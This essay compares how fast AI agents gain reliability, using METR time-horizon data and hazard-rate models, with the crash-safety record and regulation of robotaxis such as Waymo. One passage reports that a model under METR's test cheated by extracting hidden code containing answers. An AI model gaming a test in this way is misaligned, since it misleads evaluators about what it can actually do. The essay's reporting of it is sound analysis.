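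Tesla's rate is also much slower than the two or three nines in five years that Karpathy remembered. At 0.6 doublings a year, Tesla would have gained only 0.9 nines in five years. The two figures probably cover different periods and define failure differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the gap shows how uncertain any estimate of the time per nine is, even for one company.

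Comparing cars with language models this way is also somewhat unfair to cars. The Tesla data come from real roads, while METR's figures for language models all come from benchmarks, sets of test tasks that a computer can usually mark. METR expects these tasks to be easier than real work of the same kind. But owners may use Tesla's software only where they know it works. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to include it.

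Progress was fast even where language models were weak. METR found that time horizons on tasks that involve clicking through websites and programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. Agents for this kind of office work were about two years behind in early 2025, but there was no sign that each doubling took them longer.

### METR's measurements in 2026

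In January 2026 METR expanded its main test set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend in time horizons. Progress looks faster over more recent periods.

| System and period | Time to double the horizon | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's software, 2025 study | 20 months | 5.5 years |
| Language models since 2019 | 196 days | 21 months |
| Language models since 2023 | 131 days | 14 months |
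| Language models since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

The fastest rate is also the least certain. METR timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It acknowledges that the choice of tasks affects the trend. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

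METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In May it added a notice to its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mainly on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these results robust.

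So there is good evidence that progress sped up between 2019 and early 2026, but not that it has kept up that pace since. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the acceleration to higher spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a large share of the computing budget. If higher spending does explain the acceleration, Karpathy's rule about work could be true even though recent gains came much faster than he expected.

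### From time horizons to nines

A tenfold gain in the horizon adds one nine only if the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed this model for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He compared an agent to a radioactive atom, which has the same chance of decaying in any minute however long it has already lasted. One reason an agent might behave like this is that a long task consists of many small steps, and failing any of them ruins the whole task.

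Let *r* be the failure rate per hour of human work and *t* the length of the task in hours. The chance of success is then exp(−*rt*). Setting this to 50% and solving for *t* gives the 50% horizon, ln 2 ÷ *r*, or about 0.693 ÷ *r*. The 99% horizon is −ln 0.99 ÷ *r*, or about 0.01005 ÷ *r*, which is 69 times shorter. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, so by this formula it could do only tasks of about ten minutes or less with 99% reliability.

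When the chance of failing a task is small, it is roughly *rt*, the failure rate times the task's length. For a task of fixed length, adding a nine therefore means making *r* ten times smaller, which makes the 50% horizon ten times longer. An agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours to complete a one-hour task 99% of the time, 693 hours for 99.9%, and about 6,900 hours for 99.99%.

With a 12-hour horizon, an agent would complete 94% of one-hour tasks. Reaching 99.99% would take just over nine more doublings, or a little over two years at the rate since 2024 and about five at the rate since 2019. Both estimates are well short of Karpathy's decade, but they depend on the trend continuing far beyond anything METR has measured.

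### Why a nine probably takes more than a tenfold gain

Ord's model can be tested by comparing the horizons at 80% and 50% reliability. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the horizon measure, found it to be between a sixth and a quarter as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon.

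That last ratio partly reflects how METR fits its curve. Language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced the results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, still more than a threefold difference. The failures on easy tasks were real, though, and an agent that works unattended would have to avoid them.

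Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change as a task goes on. The chance of success is exp(−(*t* ÷ *s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the length of task an agent can manage and *k* sets how the risk changes. Ord's original model is the special case *k* = 1. When *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones.

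This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he takes *k* ≈ 0.6 as typical and concludes that agents do worse on short tasks than he had thought. At *k* = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times as long as the 80% one, which is closer to what METR finds.

The change greatly affects the time per nine. At a fixed task length, a tenfold cut in failures now needs a horizon 10^(1/*k*) times longer. That is 13 times longer (3.7 doublings) at *k* = 0.9 and 46 times longer (5.5 doublings) at *k* = 0.6. At *k* = 0.6, each nine takes about 16 months if horizons grow at the rate since 2024, and three years at the rate since 2019.

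At *k* = 0.6, the agent with a 12-hour horizon also starts lower, completing about 86% of one-hour tasks instead of 94%. Reaching 99.99% would take nearly 18 doublings, or a little over four years at the faster rate and nine and a half at the slower one. So Karpathy's decade is compatible with METR's long-run trend after all. But by then the formula gives a 50% horizon of over a thousand working years, which no one could test. Developers might also find ways to reduce failures on short tasks without making agents better at long ones.

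There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that his curve and METR's fit about equally well, because they nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the evidence is. At 99% reliability, the time horizons they give differ by a factor of 20, according to Ord, who calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, but its whole set has 228 tasks.

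An 80% success rate is only 0.7 nines, so most of the evidence that language models improve quickly comes from before they reach the first nine (90%). Karpathy's march is mostly about the later nines, so this is a serious weakness in any comparison with cars.

### Risky minutes and hard tasks

Hamilton's result doesn't prove that agents get safer as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the same curve can appear if the risk stays constant within each task but some tasks are riskier than others. The agent fails most of the risky tasks whether they are short or long, and the easier tasks keep the success rate up as length increases.

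Repeated attempts at the same task help to distinguish between the two explanations. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one that is four times as long. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, provided that long tasks aren't riskier per minute than short ones. So the 50% horizon for four straight successes should be four times shorter than for one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents repeat their successes more often than a constant risk would predict, and a falling risk would make the mismatch worse.

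In his own analysis, Zhao found no model whose risk clearly fell during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise, but the results from the newer data depended on how METR had obtained the human times. He thinks the cause could also be that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for agents.

One of METR's examples suggests that human time is at least part of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

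If a company can tell beforehand which tasks an agent always gets right, it could hand over those tasks long before the agent's average success rate reaches 99%, much as Waymo began with easy streets. But METR typically runs each task only six to eight times, and an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at a task at least 99% of the time, the company would need to see about 300 attempts without a failure.

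## How safe driverless cars are, and how many miles it takes to show it

Proving that a car is safe takes the same arithmetic as proving that an agent is reliable, but fatal crashes are so rare that the proof requires an enormous number of miles. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet with ten times that death rate would still have a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without a death.

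Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. In the simplest case, nobody dies. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. We can be 95% confident that the fleet's death rate is no worse than *F* once this chance has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*), which for the human rate is 275 million miles. (Since ln 0.05 is about −3, dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer.)

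Google had 55 self-driving cars at the time, and they had driven about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and two deaths to 578 million.

It can take much more driving to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile, a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement. They concluded that no company could establish by test driving that its cars were safe before putting them into service.

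But the distance falls steeply if the cars are much better than people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters for a very safe fleet, but it hardly affects the 11-billion-mile estimate, since a fleet driving that far would have about 100 deaths. An exact calculation shows that cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of being shown to be safer within 580 million miles.

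Injuries are also much easier to study, because 77 were reported per 100 million miles. At that rate, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over its 271.3 million rider-only miles to the end of June 2026, 82% fewer than its human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports 0.01 per million miles against a benchmark of 0.21, or 95% fewer. By these figures, Waymo is about three-quarters of a nine ahead of human drivers on injury crashes and 1.3 nines ahead on serious ones.

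The 95% reduction is based on only three serious Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing for chance, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the true reduction could be as small as 85% or as large as 99%.

The count may also be incomplete. Waymo calls a crash serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If five of the unknown cases were serious, the reduction would be 86%.

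The figure for all injury crashes is much more certain because it is based on more crashes. Waymo had about 183, while human drivers would have had 1,024. The reduction was greatest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the benchmark, and these made up almost half of its total.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 72 of them, someone ran into the Waymo, including 48 in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

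Waymo wrote the crash descriptions that Understanding AI relied on, though. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read similar descriptions from every company that files them. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven. A careful human reader might do better, but would still depend on the company's wording.

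### Checks by insurers

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property and crashes in which a person was driving, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged that 22% of the crashes were or might be worth reporting, and they counted the doubtful ones as worth reporting.

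Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The researchers chose their own benchmark and did not have to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, but they had to take the mileage from Waymo because federal rules don't require companies to report it.

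The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate there could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and the true reduction there could be as small as 4%.

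Insurance claims are a different kind of check, because they depend on who was liable as well as who was in the crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re found nine property damage claims and two injury claims by other people against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. When the comparison was limited to people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. However, Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the research, so this study is less independent than the IIHS one.

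| Measure | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash worth reporting to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Property-damage claims (Swiss Re) | 9 | 75 | 88% | 77–95% |
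| Injury claims (Swiss Re) | 2 | 25 | 92% | 71–99% |

The intervals for Waymo and Swiss Re account only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes or claims. They leave out any error in the human benchmark, which is what most of the dispute is about.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo and IIHS both leave freeways out of their comparisons, for human drivers as well as driverless cars, so the results are fair for city streets but can't be extended to freeways. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Waymo's two recalls over closed freeway lanes give some reason to expect a weaker record on freeways.

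Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data count human drivers' crashes the same way. The rule is reasonable, but it can leave out harm that a Waymo helps cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Apparently neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Understanding AI found that Waymo's cars almost always erred by being too cautious, and a car that stops in the wrong place can cause this kind of crash.

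Another objection is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang's study of crash types found that someone was hurt in 14% of the more severe driverless crashes when the car was empty and in 44% when it was occupied. Overall, someone was hurt in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, and the same percentages applied to them, their injury rate would have been about 56% higher, but they would still have had 72% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also down by 82%.

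Teoh and colleagues point out that empty cars might make the roads more dangerous by adding traffic. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but the threshold is much higher than that. At Waymo's reported crash rates, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

Critics can also question Waymo's adjustment for unreported injury crashes, which raises the human benchmark by almost half. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

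The choice of benchmark matters more in San Francisco. Waymo gives extra weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which raises its San Francisco benchmark to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo's method probably better reflects the streets where its cars drive, since people crash more often in dense city centres. But the size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the weighting.

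We can avoid relying on Waymo's benchmark by comparing its injury rate with the IIHS figure for human drivers across all four cities. Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles, 55% lower than the human rate of 1.49. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its figure includes minor injuries that many people would never report. The choice of benchmark could therefore change our estimate of how much safer Waymo's cars are, but probably not the conclusion that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets.

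A less obvious mistake, which can make robotaxis look worse than they are, is to compare their crash rate with the national rate of crashes instead of the rate of vehicles in crashes. There are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally but 3.3 vehicles in crashes, because the average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. A robotaxi company reports every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. News sites compared Tesla unfavorably with a rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, or 2 per million, which is close to the 1.9 figure.

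A lower crash rate than human drivers is also a modest standard, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. IIHS considers the comparison a fair way to judge whether robotaxis improve on current driving, but it doesn't show how safe they could or should be.

### Deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

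Someone other than Waymo seems to have started each of these crashes. But we can't ignore them, because the human figures also include drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. In July, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo, in a crash that left a woman critically injured, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo's count of serious crashes will include some like this no matter how well its software drives.

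Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is about twice the RAND figure, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had been in at least two by the end of June 2026. If there were only two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. If there was an unknown third, the chance of having three or fewer is 15%.

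The evidence on deaths favours Waymo but doesn't yet meet the usual 95% standard. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, because it thinks its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. By Kalra and Paddock's method, which uses the lower national death rate, a fleet with three deaths needs 711 million miles to meet the 95% standard. Waymo would reach that distance around the middle of 2028 at its late-2026 pace, but would need more miles if anyone else died.

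Simulation can provide some evidence sooner. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, then simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on Waymo's own simulator, and replaying crashes that humans caused can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

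### Proof that came years after the service

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public after about 65,000 driverless miles. At the Phoenix benchmark crash rate, human drivers would have had an 88% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, so Waymo's doing so was very weak evidence of safety. The company had to rely on supervised driving, simulation and its safety case. Its driverless cars had covered less than a million miles by the end of 2022, and passed Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 3.9 million miles only in 2023.

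Waymo's researchers published peer-reviewed comparisons covering 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. The independent IIHS study appeared in July 2026, almost six years after the service opened. By then, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week. The early miles did not provide enough evidence to judge safety, but anyone who waited for independent proof would have missed most of the progress.

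The crash rate is also a poor measure of how quickly Waymo gained further nines. Its first peer-reviewed comparison found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the latest figure, after 38 times as many miles, is 82%. Waymo has changed its benchmark and moved into harder areas since then, so the software may have improved more than the crash rate did. But even perfect software could not have lowered the rate much. Teoh and colleagues thought that Waymo's car was or might have been mainly responsible for ten of its 64 crashes. Removing those ten would have improved the rate by less than a tenth of a nine, because the rest depend mostly on other people's driving.

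All of this evidence also comes from one company, on city streets, in places with little or no snow. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes in the IIHS study that were or might have been worth reporting, but nobody outside the company could calculate a comparable rate without the cars' mileage. Tesla's driverless record is still too short to be conclusive. Waymo has shown that software can drive more safely than humans within a limited operating domain, but not that the industry has solved driving.

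AI companies will face the same problem when they try to prove that agents are safe to leave unsupervised. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a disastrous mistake no more than once in 100,000 tasks, a company would need about 300,000 tasks without such a mistake. Many copies of the agent could complete those tasks in a few days. But while people usually notice a car crash at once, a security hole in a program may go unnoticed for months. The company might not know the result until long after the test ended.

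## Did engineering or regulation and public acceptance set the pace?

By late 2026, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but they still could not legally drive around New York or Washington, D.C., with nobody at the wheel. Some people conclude that the need for legal permission delayed robotaxis more than insufficient reliability did. If they are right, self-driving is a poor guide to how long technical work takes, and AI agents that need no permit could arrive much sooner than robotaxis did.

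Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026), a law firm's review, attributes the slow pace to weak consumer demand and slow progress towards uniform rules, and denies that the technology stagnated. The case for this view is strong. A company can't finish testing a driverless car in a state that requires a driver, however good the software is. It also has less reason to spend billions on the software if the biggest markets may stay closed. It can be sued over every crash in its fleet, and *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) calls the industry that profits from such lawsuits the biggest obstacle to safer cars. On this view, even the extra nines were a political requirement, because a company whose whole programme could end after one notorious death had to make its cars much safer than human drivers before removing the safety driver.

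The federal regulator, NHTSA, partly agrees. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it says the patchwork of state rules has "stifled innovation for years".

People who blame engineering reply that passengers also had to wait in states where driverless cars were legal.

### States that allowed driverless cars early

| State | Driverless cars legal from | First driverless rides for the public | Wait |
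|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020, Waymo near Phoenix | 2 years 7 months |
| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022, Cruise in Austin | 5 years 3 months |
| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026, Waymo in Miami | 6 years 6 months |

The Arizona date is when Governor Doug Ducey issued a 2018 order stating that a car could drive with nobody aboard. He had already welcomed testing in a looser order in 2015, and Waymo was testing cars with empty driver's seats in Chandler before the 2018 order. The wait is about five years if counted from 2015. In Texas, Cruise started with only a few riders, and Waymo didn't open in Austin until seven and a half years after the law took effect. The Texas law also stopped cities from adding their own rules, so no city council could have kept robotaxis out.

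Waymo's choice of cities also counts against the argument that regulation set the pace. Its second city was San Francisco, although California required permits from two separate agencies. A company held back mainly by permits would have gone to Texas or Florida first. State law can't explain why Waymo reached those states later, but engineering may not have been the only cause, since Waymo had limited cars and staff and may have wanted the richest markets.

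Liability is harder to rule out, because an injured person can sue in any state and the rules for such lawsuits are unsettled. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations* describes a bill that would require robotaxi companies to carry $1 million in insurance. Mike Maillis, an injury lawyer, fears that under the bill a victim would have to prove that the car had a design flaw, which is expensive when the flaw is in software. He wants strict liability, which would make the owner or manufacturer pay without such proof. That would help victims and cost companies more. But Swiss Re found so few claims against Waymo that ordinary ones probably didn't slow it down. Fear of a single disastrous crash, which two companies have had, is a more plausible cause of delay.

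### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car's safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 350 feet from her, traveling at 43 mph, and a car braking hard from that speed could have stopped in under 80 feet. But the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it did, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software predicted a collision with 1.2 seconds left, but its response was delayed by one second.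 The engineers had added this delay because false alarms were making the car brake.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber shut down its Arizona operation in May and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car. The NTSB mainly blamed the safety driver, but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight.

Arizona did not stop any other company, however. Waymo launched its paid service near Phoenix nine months after the crash, with safety drivers aboard. Uber, which lost permission, also seems to have had much worse software than Waymo. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's latest figure in California was about 5,600. The gap is 2.6 nines, though the two companies probably counted interventions differently.

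### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to pull over out of traffic after that kind of collision, so it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

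Cruise then made things much worse for itself. It told reporters about the human driver and the braking but left out the dragging. The next day it showed officials a video. The California DMV later complained that the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had meant to show everything but never mentioned the dragging aloud, and that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it.

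On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road everywhere, including in states that hadn't asked it to. It later admitted filing a false report with the federal government and paid a $500,000 penalty. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

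Ten weeks before the suspension, a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, had allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. People who blame regulation are right that a company can lose in weeks the permission it took years to get. But Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 the commission let it expand to Los Angeles and the towns south of San Francisco. After both crashes, regulators acted against the company whose car had failed and left its main competitor alone.

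### Baidu and Pony.ai in China

China is a useful comparison because its city governments wanted robotaxis and could approve them without a long public fight. They grant permission in steps. A company usually tests with an employee in the driver's seat, then with one in the passenger seat, then with nobody aboard. It needs further approval to charge fares. National guidelines from December 2023 also require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis.

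In August 2022 Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, announced the country's first permits for paid rides with no staff in the car, in Wuhan and Chongqing. Each city allowed five cars, in a small area and during the day. Pony.ai, a Chinese start-up founded in 2016, had permission for paid driverless rides in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen by the summer of 2025. Baidu claimed 250,000 driverless rides a week that October, six months after Waymo reached the same number.

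Chinese companies started driverless service later than Waymo and grew at a broadly similar pace. They should have been years ahead if American rules had been the main cause of the delay. This comparison is weaker evidence than the waits in Texas and Florida, because Baidu and Pony.ai also started work later than Google, and Chinese officials limited the number of cars.

### American rules in late 2026

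California's April 2026 rules are the most detailed in the United States, but the required test miles are easy to complete. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish the 50,000 miles required for one testing phase in 25 days, though heavy trucks need 500,000 miles. Preparing the safety case and waiting for officials to review it could take longer. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the Public Utilities Commission, and Covington notes that the new rules don't change the commission's requirements.

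The new rules also close a gap in enforcement. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to cite. Officers can now send the company a notice of noncompliance. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) quotes Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, as saying that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He thinks the notices will matter only if somebody acts on them.

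The California DMV says it can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars drive. In 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep driving on other streets. Milder penalties like this make a single failure less likely to end a whole programme, so companies should have less reason to delay a launch.

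Federal vehicle standards are a different kind of obstacle, because they were written for cars with human drivers. They cover equipment such as brake controls, mirrors and windscreen wipers, but not how well software drives. Waymo has mostly avoided the problem by adding its sensors to ordinary cars, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company therefore didn't need a federal exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It needed exemptions from parts of eight standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

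Zoox got its exemption from the federal standards at the end of July 2026. It may now deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, but it still needs state permits. It had been giving free rides in Las Vegas since September 2025, so the standards probably delayed its paid service by most of a year. The annual cap matters less, since Zoox had only 105 robotaxis in the summer of 2026.

NHTSA is also rewriting the standards so that companies won't need exemptions. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). A later proposal would do the same for manual turn signals (Land Line, *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*).

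Only Congress could replace the state rules completely. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning a driverless vehicle if its manufacturer had prepared a safety case that met the act's requirements, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo supports the bill and unions oppose it. A House panel approved it 12 to 11 in February, after one of its two sponsors withdrew her support over the current draft, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). It had not advanced further by October. A bill with a framework for driverless trucks passed a House committee 62 to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

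### New York, Boston and Washington

New York still requires a licensed driver behind the wheel, and Waymo has been testing in New York City and Buffalo with one. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, for which each company would pay $1 million, but she withdrew the plan in February 2026. Streetsblog Empire State's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* attributes the withdrawal to an unusual alliance of unions, safety campaigners and a drivers' group backed by Uber. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that the city's mayor and taxi industry are also opposed. Massachusetts has also limited testing to cars with a safety driver, and in 2025 Boston councillors proposed a city rule that would require one.

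Waymo might not be ready for either city even if the law changed. Both have snowy winters, and Waymo still had little experience with them. Michigan has allowed driverless cars since 2016, but Waymo hadn't opened in Detroit by November 2026.

In Washington, D.C., the law is more likely to have blocked a service that Waymo could have run. Winters there are milder, and Waymo had driven more than 300,000 test miles in the city by July 2026, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. But Waymo could not begin the last stage of preparation, testing with an empty driver's seat, because the law allows tests only with a safety driver. That stage had recently taken Waymo two or three months in other cities.

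Councilmember Charles Allen proposed a bill that would have allowed driverless service by 2028. The original version included a $6 million three-year permit and a tax of 15 cents a mile. To win over his colleagues, Allen added a limit of 200 cars per company and 800 in all, and a right for Uber and Lyft drivers to bargain collectively. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* reports that the bill still failed in committee on 12 November, on a 3–3 vote.

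The opponents gave several reasons. Councilmember Zachary Parker said he supported bringing in autonomous vehicles but worried about the people who would lose work. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George said the city "cannot be a guinea pig" for a technology still being tested, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. The members who voted no also mentioned the city's motorcades and protests. The concern about motorcades had some basis, because police direct traffic by hand around them, and Waymo's second freeway recall that month concerned cars that failed to respond properly to police doing this.

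Other objections would remain even if the software drove perfectly. In *When You Take Away the Drivers* (The Progressive, 2026), a wheelchair user writes about relying on drivers to lower the ramp and strap the wheelchair in place. A driverless car has nobody to do either. Taxi drivers also have more to lose from a reliable robotaxi than from an unreliable one.

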